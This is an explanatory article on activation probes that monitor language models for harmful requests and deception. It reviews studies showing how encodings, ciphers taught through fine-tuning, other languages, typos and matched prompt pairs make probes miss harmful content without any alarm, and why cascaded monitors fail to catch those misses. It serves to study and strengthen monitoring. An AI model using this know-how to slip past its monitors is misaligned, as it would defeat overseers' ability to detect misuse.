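# How ordinary changes of input make harmfulness and deception probes miss what they should detect

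## What does an activation probe read, and how can it fail unnoticed?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe turns some of those numbers into a single score for a property such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is deceptive. Researchers first used probes to study what neural networks represent, and developers now also use them to monitor live systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google DeepMind to deploy probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of its Gemini model. Probes often score almost perfectly on test data that resemble their training data, but miss many cases when the same content appears in a form that was not in the training data.

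### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, has 80 layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers. Most probes use the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. A token's activation also depends on the tokens before it, so the activation of a question's last token carries information about the whole question.

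To build a probe, a developer collects labelled examples, runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer and fits a classifier to them. The model itself stays unchanged. In a linear probe the classifier is a single line of arithmetic:

s = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a fixed offset. The dot means multiplying each number in x by the matching number in w and adding up the products. Fitting, usually by logistic regression, picks w and b so that harmful training examples score high and benign ones low. The probe flags an input when s exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets before deployment using separate validation data. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of errors that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

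The score depends only on an activation's position along w, so an activation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing the score, as Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. For example, if activations have just two numbers, w = (1, 0) and b = 0, the points (3, 0) and (3, 50) both score 3, while the nearer point (2, 0) scores 2. A change of input can therefore move the activations a long way without affecting detection, or move them slightly in the wrong direction and make the probe miss something. Tsatsos found a harmless change when he kept the prompts fixed and changed the model. He trained probes on four base models and applied them, unaltered, to later models derived from those bases. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes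 still separated the two classes about as well as before.

The fitting procedure makes w track whatever differs between the two classes of training examples, whether or not that is harm. Alarming vocabulary may account for a good part of the difference. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of benign prompts that sound harmful.

A prompt has many tokens, so the developer must also decide which activations to use. A single-position probe uses one token, usually the last. Pooling scores every token and combines the scores using a plain mean, a mean with learned weights (attention pooling), or the maximum. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared these methods on conversations that could have substantial real-world consequences. The last-token probe did consistently poorly and attention pooling did best by a small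 margin. They suggest this is probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. A single-position probe depends on the activation at that one position, while a mean can dilute the effect of one harmful sentence in a long document.

A harmfulness probe reads whatever request the user writes, while a deception probe reads the model's own answer. To train a deception probe, researchers often pair one sentence with two opposite instructions. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), for example, the same true statement about the Eiffel Tower appears once under an instruction to pretend to be honest and once under an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. The sentence is identical, so the label comes from the instruction. At test time, that probe scores every token of the response and averages the scores, whereas Kumar (2026),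 in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, uses only the last token of the generated answer. Some probes read both the request and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes probes at Anthropic that score the two together while the answer is still streaming out.

Much of the appeal of probes is their low cost. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads everything, which Kramár and colleagues note could double the cost if that model is comparably capable. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model already computes, so the only extra computation is running a small classifier. McKenzie and colleagues put the saving at about a millionfold against language-model monitors of similar performance, and Kramár and colleagues put it at more than 10,000-fold. Anthropic's system runs a linear probe on all traffic and sends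 only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive second stage. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful (or deceptive) cases that the probe flags. The share it misses is the false negative rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that the probe flags. Lowering the probe's threshold raises both recall and FPR. Since almost all traffic is benign, developers can tolerate only a small FPR, and researchers commonly report recall at an FPR of 1%.

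AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a probe's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful case scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Gao (2026) objects in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that AUROC averages over many thresholds that no operator would ever use.

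An idealized example shows how a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many harmful cases. Suppose benign and harmful scores follow bell curves with means 0 and 3, both with standard deviation 1. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which one benign case in a hundred exceeds. This threshold is 0.67 standard deviations below the harmful mean, so 75% of harmful cases exceed it. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one. The difference between their scores has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so it is positive 98.3% of the time.

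Now the inputs change, but the threshold stays at 2.33. In one scenario, all scores drop by 1. In the other, only the harmful scores drop.

| | Benign mean | Harmful mean | AUROC | FPR at 2.33 | Recall at 2.33 | FPR needed for 75% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0 | 3 | 0.983 | 1% | 75% | 1% |
| Both classes drop | −1 | 2 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% | 1% |
| Only harmful scores drop | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 1% | 37% | 9% |

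Recall halves whether the scores of both classes drop or only the harmful scores do. If both drop, the probe still ranks requests as well as before, and lowering the threshold to 1.33 fully restores its performance. If only the harmful scores drop, the classes overlap more. Lowering the threshold to 1.33 still restores the 75% recall, but the probe then flags 9% of benign requests. No threshold restores the old trade-off between recall and false positives, so the developer needs a different probe, a different read-out or other training data.

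Researchers have found signs of both causes. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that harmfulness scores fell in languages with little text on the web, while harmful and harmless prompts stayed separable. One or two labelled examples per class in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold. This pattern is close to the second row of the table. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) disputes this interpretation. When the test included hard negatives, which are benign prompts that share the wording of harmful ones, AUROC itself fell sharply in low-resource languages. The cause a researcher finds can therefore depend on which benign prompts are in the test.

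The third row has a clearer example, which is also subtler than the table suggests. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added a few ordinary typing errors to each message. AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.9925, a change most readers of a results table would overlook, but recall at 1% FPR fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, and recalibration alone could not close the gap. The idealized bell curves predict a similar drop, from 96% recall at an AUROC of 0.998 to 87% at 0.9925, so when AUROC is close to 1, losing half a point corresponds to losing roughly ten points of recall at this FPR.

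Recall at a low FPR can be worse than the AUROC would suggest if scores followed bell curves. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, ran a linear probe on Llama-2 against twelve families of jailbreak prompts, designed to get around a model's refusals. Its AUROC averaged 0.950, for which bell curves would predict about 50% recall at 1% FPR, but the measured average was 36%. The comparison is rough because the AUROC and the recall are both means over the families. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data and caught 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% FPR; their best language-model monitor caught 55%. Gao tested a monitor that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out instructions planted in its tool results. It reached an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 unsafe cases at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms. Gao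 considers the test too small to support a firm claim, having required 40 unsafe cases in advance.

Thresholds can also be off in the other direction, producing more false positives than intended. Tehabsim and colleagues set their linear probe's threshold for a 5% FPR on curated benign instructions, but on prompts from real users the FPR was between 12% and 20%, depending on the model. On Llama-2, the probe detected 95% of jailbreak prompts with the original threshold and 71% once the researchers reset it on real-user prompts. For malicious-prompt classifiers, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A recall figure is almost impossible to interpret without the FPR measured on the same kind of traffic.

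### Why the failure is silent

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently" when their inputs change, whereas well-designed software would issue a warning. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) defines a silent failure more narrowly, as a case that the classifier gets wrong and a separate confidence score fails to flag.

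A basic linear probe has no separate confidence score. Its only measure of certainty is the distance of s from the threshold, and s comes from the same calculation, w · x + b, that produced the error. If a harmful request in an unfamiliar form gets s = −4, logistic regression converts this into a 2% probability of harm, which a harmless request for a soup recipe might also get.

Live traffic is unlabeled, so the developer can see how many requests the probe flagged but not how many it should have flagged. People tend to complain when their innocent requests are blocked, but someone whose harmful request went through has no reason to.

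Because harmful requests are rare, missing more of them barely changes the total number of flags. With the bell curves above and a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the probe flags 75 harmful requests and about 10,000 benign ones before any shift. If only the harmful scores drop, it flags 37 harmful requests and the same 10,000 benign ones. The total falls by 38, which is less than the random variation of about 100. If the scores of both classes drop, the change is easier to spot when all the traffic shifts at once, since false alarms fall from 10,000 to around 440. But if only one request in a hundred arrives in the new form, the total falls by about 95, which is again within the noise.

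A second monitor does not necessarily help, because in a cascade it examines only what the probe passes on. One design that Kramár and colleagues tested consults a language model when the probe's score falls in an uncertain middle band. If the probe confidently clears an input it should have flagged, the score falls outside that band and the language model never checks the input.

The developer computed the headline AUROC once, before deployment, on data without the shift, so it cannot change until somebody measures again. Even a new AUROC computed within the shifted data would still be 0.983 if the scores of both classes had dropped together. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about updates to the model rather than changes of input: the signal usually survives, but the old probe no longer matches it, and the failure is "invisible without remeasurement".

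### What counts as an unoptimized shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the inputs a developer trained a probe on and the inputs it later receives. The shift is unoptimized if nobody used the probe's scores or gradients to search for it (the gradient indicates which small change to an input would lower the score fastest). Here is one harmless question, "How long should I boil an egg?", after five unoptimized changes.

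| What changes | The egg question afterwards |
|---|---|
| Encoding | "Ubj ybat fubhyq V obvy na rtt?", with every letter moved 13 places along the alphabet |
| Language | "Nichemshe yai kwa muda gani?", in Swahili |
| Fiction | A short story in which an apprentice cook puts the question to her grandmother |
| Length | The original sentence, somewhere inside 300 pages of meeting minutes |
| Format | The question as a field in a data file, or in lower case with a typo and no question mark |

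A capable model can recover the question after each of these changes, so a monitor should handle them too. People also make several of these changes every day without thinking about a monitor.

The definition depends on how an input was produced, regardless of motive. Someone who writes in cipher hoping to slip past a filter, but never tests the text against the probe, has produced an unoptimized shift, whereas someone who tries a thousand rewordings and keeps the one with the lowest score has produced an adversarial input. Published jailbreak prompts are harder to classify. Tehabsim and colleagues used them as released, without optimizing them against the detectors, but some originally came from an automated search against a language model's refusals. Whether failures on such inputs should be called adversarial is a separate question from whether the probe catches them. The definition also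 covers harmful requests in ordinary English that come from a different collection than the one the developer trained on.

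## How much does a harmfulness probe miss on datasets it was not trained on?

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used one English collection of harmful requests to train probes on seven language models, then tested the probes on other collections. Every probe missed more than half of the harmful requests in each new collection, and some missed nearly all of them. The study appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

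### Detection on unfamiliar collections

The seven models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues took the last token's activation at the last layer. They fitted a support vector machine (SVM) to these activations. An SVM is a classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class.

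Each probe was trained on up to 500 harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and up to 500 benign prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions for training AI assistants. Accuracy was between 98.8% and 100% on the 20% of prompts held back from training.

The table gives the percentage of each of three other datasets that the same probes flagged, with BT for probes trained on BeaverTailsEval and FQ for those trained on ForbiddenQuestions. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the same as recall. Dolly contains only benign instructions, so every flag is a false positive.

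| Model | HarmBench (BT) | AdvBench (BT) | Dolly, benign (BT) | HarmBench (FQ) | AdvBench (FQ) | Dolly, benign (FQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 29.5 | 34.2 | 15.4 | 7.5 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| Gemma-3-27b | 16.5 | 21.7 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0 | 41.7 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.0 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.5 | 12.1 | 18.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
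| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.5 | 43.4 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.0 | 36.2 | 12.4 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 5.2 |

The Llama-3.1-70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions was 99.4% accurate on held-out prompts from its own two collections, but it detected only 0.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench. Using a larger model did not reliably help, as probes on the larger Llama and Gemma models did worse than probes on the smaller ones. The training collection mattered more. Every model's probe had higher recall when trained on BeaverTailsEval, but also more false positives on Dolly.

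### Could a different threshold fix it?

Wang and colleagues report only which side of the boundary each prompt fell on. They give no AUROC and do not reset the threshold, so readers cannot tell whether the harmful prompts' scores dropped but still rank above the benign ones, or whether the two classes now overlap.

As the Dolly column shows, the Llama-3.1-70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flags 5.4% of Dolly's harmless prompts but only 0.5% of HarmBench's harmful ones. Reaching a 1% false positive rate on Dolly would require a stricter threshold, which cannot raise recall on HarmBench above 0.5%. For traffic that resembles Dolly, moving the threshold therefore cannot give this probe useful recall at a low false positive rate. Six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly.

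The published percentages leave the overall ranking almost completely unknown. The AUROC is about 0.95 if the unflagged HarmBench prompts all score just below the boundary, above the unflagged Dolly prompts, but close to 0 if they score below every Dolly prompt.

### Shortcuts in the training data

Wang and colleagues think the probes learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. The training data included only one harmful dataset and one benign one, which makes this more likely.

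Sentence type could explain part of this drop in recall, but not all of it. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of commands, such as a request for three health tips, so a probe could separate the two almost perfectly by telling questions from commands. It would then classify most of HarmBench and AdvBench as harmless, because the harmful requests there are usually commands, and its recall would fall to nearly zero, as it did. But a probe that relied only on sentence type would also flag the many ordinary questions in Dolly, and the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged at most 11% of that dataset.

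Prompt length alone can help distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, a classifier given only the number of tokens in a prompt reached an AUROC of 0.688 on AdvBench against Alpaca, but 0.534, close to chance, on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming wording.

Wang and colleagues ran three follow-up studies to find out what their probes had learned. In one, they replaced the probe with a Naive Bayes classifier, which reads no activations. It classifies a prompt by how often its words, and runs of two or three words, occur in each class of the training prompts. Its accuracy on held-out prompts ranged from 84% to 100% and mostly exceeded 95%. Vocabulary is therefore nearly enough to tell these collections apart, and a near-perfect probe score on them is weak evidence that the probe detects harm. This does not show that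 the probes rely on vocabulary, since a probe that detected harm would also score well. They tested Naive Bayes only on the collections it was trained on, so the study does not show whether it would fail on HarmBench in the same way.

In the next study, they asked GPT-4o to remove the harm from harmful prompts but keep the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes for three of the models on the original prompts and ran them on the cleaned ones. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned prompts, depending on the model and the collections, compared with at least 98.6% of the originals. Removing the harm therefore changed some of the probes' decisions, but most of what had pushed the scores over the threshold remained.

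GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts without changing their harmless meaning. The probes now correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. This is the most convincing of the follow-up results, because the prompts were harmless both before and after the rewording, so the wording must account for the difference. Part of the effect might come from the cleaning, though, because Wang and colleagues had told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words. Such replacements can produce odd sentences, which rewording would smooth out.

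The last study used the safe prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them, which Wang and colleagues attribute to trigger words such as "kill". But most XSTest prompts are also questions, so a probe that had learned to flag questions would flag many of them even without trigger words. Testing the probes on the same questions with the trigger words replaced would separate the two explanations.

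The cleaned prompts and XSTest measure false alarms, and only the table of unfamiliar collections measures lost recall. The two are plausibly connected, since a probe that responds to a sentence pattern should flag harmless prompts that have the pattern and miss harmful ones that lack it. But the follow-up studies test only for the false alarms. Wang and colleagues reworded only the cleaned prompts. A direct test for the misses would be to reword the harmful originals in the style of Alpaca and count how many the probe still catches.

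### Other layers, classifiers and models

The last layer may be a poor place to look for harmfulness, so Wang and colleagues repeated the AdvBench test at other depths in three models, with BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set. Recall remained low at every depth tested, at 23% to 33% in the first layer, 32% to 46% in a middle layer and 34% to 43% in the last. Yet the first-layer probes were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, although the model has barely begun to combine words at that depth. This fits the view that the original task was easy to solve from surface features.

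Replacing the SVM with logistic regression or a small neural network made little difference either, but this check covered only one model and only the cleaned and reworded prompts. The other classifiers raised the same false alarms, but the researchers did not test whether they would also miss the same harmful requests on HarmBench. The researchers also did not vary the token position, so a probe that pools over the whole prompt might do better.

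Safety training made no consistent difference. Wang and colleagues write that probes on instruction-tuned models generalized slightly better than probes on the base models, but their figures show this only for Gemma, where recall on AdvBench rose from 33.1% to 34.2%. Recall fell from 46.7% to 41.7% for Llama and from 45.7% to 43.4% for Qwen.

When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was safe, the models labelled 96.5% to 99.8% of HarmBench and AdvBench prompts as malicious and almost none of those from Alpaca or Dolly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. That is reasonable up to a point, but asking the question changes the input and therefore the activations. A model may be able to tell whether a request is harmful when asked, without that judgment being easy to read at the last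 token of the bare request.

Probes trained on other data have transferred much better. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) cites work by Llorente-Saguer, who fitted probes on AdvBench against Alpaca in twelve models and tested them on other collections. The mean AUROC was 0.975, although recall at a 1% FPR varied a lot with the fitting method. Schwarz also notes that the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues kept a mean AUROC above 0.91 on data outside their training distribution. These results suggest that the near-zero recall in Wang and colleagues' table shows what can happen when the training data are narrow, and is not typical of harmfulness probes. Developers can make dataset-specific shortcuts harder to learn by training on several collections, and can look for them by holding out one collection at a time.

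### Matched pairs

A probe might rank harmful requests above benign ones in a new dataset only because it detects their topic. Schwarz tested this with pairs of requests that have the same topic and similar phrasing, but only one request in each pair asks for something harmful. For example, one request might be about opening the lock on your own front door and the other about opening the lock on a neighbour's.

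*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* cites Schwarz's AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on harmful and benign prompts from separate collections, and 0.590 to 0.690 on matched pairs. These figures come from an earlier version of *The Entanglement Wall*, which Schwarz has since revised. They cover three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the full set of 163 pairs.

The weights w of the probe in that version are the average activation of the harmful training prompts minus the average activation of the benign ones. Schwarz fitted the probe on separate harmful and benign collections and applied it unchanged to the pairs. A subset of 70 contains only pairs in which Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, labelled the harmful member unsafe and the other safe.

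| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, separate collections | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| AUROC, 70 selected pairs | 0.656 | 0.692 | 0.819 |
| AUROC, all 163 pairs | 0.590 | 0.605 | 0.690 |
| Pairs in which the harmful request scores higher (of 163) | 66% | 72% | 85% |
| Benign twins flagged at 95% recall (163 pairs) | 92% | 90% | 79% |

The harmful request usually scores higher than its benign twin, but no single threshold works well across pairs. Suppose the harmful and benign requests score 5 and 4 in one pair, and 2 and 1 in another. The probe orders both pairs correctly, but a threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scores 2 also flags the benign request that scores 4. One would expect this if the score depends mostly on the topic and only a little on what the user wants done. At a 1% FPR, recall on the 163 pairs was between 7% and 15%, although with so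 few benign requests, one or two prompts determine the threshold.

The two members of each pair seem to differ in harm. When the three models answered the 70 selected pairs, a judge rated 26% to 61% of the answers to the harmful members as harmful, and at most 1.4% of the answers to their twins.

The revised version covers five models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and a newly generated main set of 70 pairs. AUROC again fell, from 0.996–0.999 on separate collections to 0.701–0.860 on these pairs. Three further sets bring the total to 450 pairs, and AUROC fell for every model on every set. Schwarz reviewed all the pairs by hand, but nobody else labelled them. An automated judge agreed that the two requests shared a topic in 93% of pairs but a phrasing in only 72%.

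With the threshold carried over from the separate collections, the main probes caught most of the harmful requests in the new set of 70 pairs but also flagged most of the harmless twins, so their errors were mainly false alarms. Logistic regression and other classifiers trained on the same collections flagged fewer twins but missed many more harmful requests. Schwarz then chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Substantial error remained, so a misplaced threshold alone cannot explain these results, though it could explain those on HarmBench.

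Another monitor in the earlier version shows the loss of recall more directly. It compares activations from the first few tokens of the model's answer with stored examples of 24 dangerous and 19 harmless kinds of request, and blocks the answer if the dangerous examples are closer on average. In a common software set-up, it blocked 89% to 99% of 480 prompts from HarmBench and two similar collections. On the 163 pairs, it blocked only 47% to 57% of the harmful requests, along with 10% to 28% of the twins. A keyword classifier had selected the 480 prompts, which probably favoured requests with overtly dangerous words and made the 89% to 99% figure higher than it would be on a broader sample.

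### Is the distinction missing from the activations?

Other ways of reading the activations separated the pairs far better. In the revised version, Schwarz fitted a probe to about 3,000 hand-reviewed requests from 43 categories. This probe rescales the activations before comparing harmful and benign averages, so that directions in which requests vary widely anyway count for less. Its training data contained no matched pairs, but its AUROC on the 70 new pairs was 0.945 to 0.974 across three models, and it scored the harmful request higher in every pair. So these models' activations contain information that separates the pairs, but the simpler probe uses it poorly.

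The probe ranked requests well but was still not a fully reliable monitor. With thresholds set on the hand-reviewed requests, this probe and a related one flagged 9 to 18 of the 70 harmless twins and caught a smaller share of harmful requests on the other sets. Schwarz changed the training data, prompt formatting, pooling and fitting method together, so the study does not establish which change produced the improvement.

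The revised version also adds a test that the Naive Bayes comparison lacked. Schwarz trained text-only classifiers, which weight words or short character sequences by how distinctive they are, on the separate collections and then ran them on the matched pairs. Like the activation probes, they ranked prompts from the separate collections well, but ranked the pairs much less well. Because these classifiers read no activations, the result strengthens the case that surface features are one cause of this pattern, although activation probes may fail for a different reason.

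Matching by topic did not remove every surface cue either. In the earlier version, word-based classifiers trained on some of the pairs reached an AUROC of about 0.85 on others, but only 0.56 to 0.60 when Schwarz held out a whole batch that a language model had generated separately. Activation probes trained on the pairs fell from 0.89–0.93 to 0.66–0.78. They still did better than the word-based classifiers, but part of what they had learned did not carry over to the held-out batch. With the threshold set for 95% recall, even the probe that did best on held-back pairs would have blocked at least 80% of XSTest's prompts.

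## Can a probe detect a harmful request written in a cipher or encoding?

The harmful requests in HarmBench and in the matched pairs were in plain English, which the monitored model could read. It may not be able to read a cipher. A probe uses only the model's activations, so it can detect the harm in an encoded request only if the model has recovered some of the meaning. In several of the published tests with encoded requests, the model had probably recovered almost none.

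### When is a low score a miss?

In the English version of the egg question, "boil" is a common word, and its activation carries information about cooking from the early layers on. In ROT13, the 13-place letter shift shown earlier, "boil" becomes "obvy", which usually reaches the model as a few fragments unrelated to eggs. The meaning enters the activations only if later layers undo the substitution.

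An encoded harmful request can therefore end in three ways:

| Outcome | Model recovers the meaning | Probe flags the request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread | No | No | The model has no harmful request to act on |
| Read and detected | Yes | Yes | The monitor works |
| Read and missed | Yes | No | The model may comply, and no alarm goes off |

A probe's failure to flag an encoded request is dangerous only when the model can read the request. A model that cannot read it cannot give a useful answer, and its activations contain no harmful content for the probe to detect. An AI agent might run a decoding program on text it cannot read itself, but the decoded text then enters the model's context, where the probe can check it in plain English.

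Whether a probe can detect an encoded request depends on the model as well as on the encoding. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) taught one cipher to models of several sizes. The models that did better on science questions in plain English also did much better on the same questions in cipher. A future model may therefore be able to read an encoding that today's model cannot, and its probe may never have been tested on ciphertext the model understands.

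A probe may have low recall on encoded requests because the model can't read them or because the probe misses harmful requests that the model has read. The simplest way to check for reading without relying on the probe is to ask the model to write out the plain text. Many models fail at this when the cipher is unfamiliar. *Rashid* (2026) describes a framework that uses substitution ciphers to create languages that are new to a model. When the researchers prompted the model to decipher such text before translating it, it failed in every variant they tried. They say that training, more specific instructions or more data might change this.

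Even ROT13, which is common on the web, is hard for some capable models. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports prompting four open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1, to reason in ROT13. None produced legible text, even when asked for the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, was able to do it. This tested writing, and a model may read a cipher better than it writes one.

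### Before and after a model learns the cipher

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tested the same probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after the model had learned a cipher. The probes looked for harmful intent involving biological agents. The researchers compared their own segment-level probe, which raises a flag only when several stretches of text score high together, with three other ways of pooling token scores.

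The researchers rewrote the user's text in five character-level ciphers, which replaced letters, reordered them within words or turned them into numbers. They chose ciphers they considered rare in language models' training data. For each cipher, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on conversations in which both the user and the assistant wrote in that cipher, and on lessons in encoding and decoding it. They did not retrain the probes, which had been trained on the original model.

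The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC over the five ciphers.

| Probe | Before the model learned the cipher | After the model learned the cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax pooling | 0.570–0.632 | 0.966–0.988 |
| Attention pooling | 0.573–0.672 | 0.965–0.989 |
| Sliding-window mean | 0.617–0.662 | 0.965–0.989 |
| Segment-level | 0.613–0.642 | 0.971–0.989 |

The segment-level probe reached 0.999 on plain text. The abstract gives an AUROC of "over 98.85%" on the ciphers, but only one of the probe's five values exceeds that figure.

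Because the probes stayed the same, the improvement must come from the model. Once the model could read a cipher, it represented harmful requests in that cipher in a way the old weights w could detect, much as it did for English. Tsatsos's frozen probes likewise kept working on later versions of their models.

He and colleagues conclude from the low AUROC that the original model could not interpret the ciphers. But the AUROC would also be low if the model had read the requests and the probes had missed them. The recovery after fine-tuning makes their explanation more likely, since a probe that missed ciphertext the model could already read would have no obvious reason to start working. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, asked the same model to write out prompts in 19 encodings, and it never succeeded for 12 of them. This supports the explanation only indirectly,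 because their list of encodings differs from the five ciphers He and colleagues used.

The recovery is also less complete than the AUROCs suggest. If scores followed bell curves, an AUROC of 0.999 would mean 98% recall at a 1% FPR, and AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.989 would mean roughly 64% to 82%. He et al. do not report recall on the ciphers, so the actual loss in recall is unknown. They also do not test whether a threshold set on plain text still gives the intended FPR on ciphertext. Tsatsos found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another even without a cipher.

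A probe may also detect a request that the model only partly understands. Youstra and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even after fine-tuning, was too weak at reasoning in cipher to be useful to an attacker, so they used the 70-billion-parameter version instead. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models of He and colleagues may therefore recover enough of a request for a probe to identify its topic, but too little to answer it well.

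### Ciphers that were absent from the probe's training data

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. A customer could teach the model a private cipher and then send it harmful requests that look meaningless to anyone else. Youstra and colleagues built a benchmark for this threat. It includes seven versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct trained to use ciphers and several versions fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, such as answering questions about proteins.

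Their monitor is a linear probe on the last token's activation at layer 32 of 80. Unlike He and colleagues, they included ciphertext in the training data, using activations from four of the cipher-trained models and from the ordinary fine-tuned models. They held back the other three ciphers for testing. The probe flagged 96.8% and 99.3% of harmful requests in the two that resembled training ciphers, and 99.5% in the third, which was a new kind of cipher. Its accuracy was at least 99.6% on the test sets for the ordinary fine-tuned models.

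Monitors that read only the text did worse on some of the ciphers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.2% of the enciphered requests in any of the seven test sets. A frontier model told to look for encoded messages flagged every request in five of the sets, but 46% and 81% in the other two.

A serious weakness of the probe's results, however, is that every enciphered prompt in the benchmark is harmful, because Youstra and colleagues chose to leave harmless use of a cipher-trained model undefined. The probe could therefore get a perfect score by flagging harmful requests in plain text and everything in cipher. It might not even need to recognize ciphertext, since it could learn to tell a maliciously fine-tuned model from an ordinary one. A provider might be content to block all ciphertext from such a model, but the 99.5% result doesn't show whether the probe detects harm through a cipher.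 Sending the same models the egg question in cipher would help show whether it does.

Another finding by Youstra and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this hundreds of times. The first 100 or so probes all separated the classes almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that harmfulness occupies many directions, so a single probe may miss some of them. But two classes that also differ in format would be separable along many directions too. Pushing the model's activations along some of these directions changed how it responded to a harmful plain-text request, which is some evidence that those directions involve more than format.

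Results differ on whether training on plain text is enough. Youstra and colleagues found that a probe trained only on plain text generalized poorly to ciphers, and that adding a single family of ciphers to its training data improved it dramatically. But probes that He and colleagues trained without ciphertext still ranked enciphered requests well. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since the first study reports accuracy at a threshold and the second reports AUROC. The first study's probe also used only the last token, while the second study's probes combined scores from the whole exchange.

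The extra training ciphers may instead have taught the probe to treat ciphertext itself as harmful. That would produce the sudden improvement that Youstra and colleagues observed, and their test data could not show whether this happened.

### Encodings that nobody taught the model

Zhang and colleagues studied two content guards, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion), which are separate language models that label prompts as safe or unsafe. Nobody had fine-tuned either guard on the encodings. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a guard that misses an encoded harmful request failed to recover the content, or recovered it and returned "safe" anyway. More training on safe and unsafe labels could fix only the second problem.

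To test whether the guard had decoded the prompts, they fitted a probe to its activations on plain-text prompts and applied the probe unchanged to its activations on the encoded versions. They didn't refit the probe on encoded prompts because a refitted probe can succeed by using any feature that differs between the harmful and benign prompts, even if the guard hasn't decoded them.

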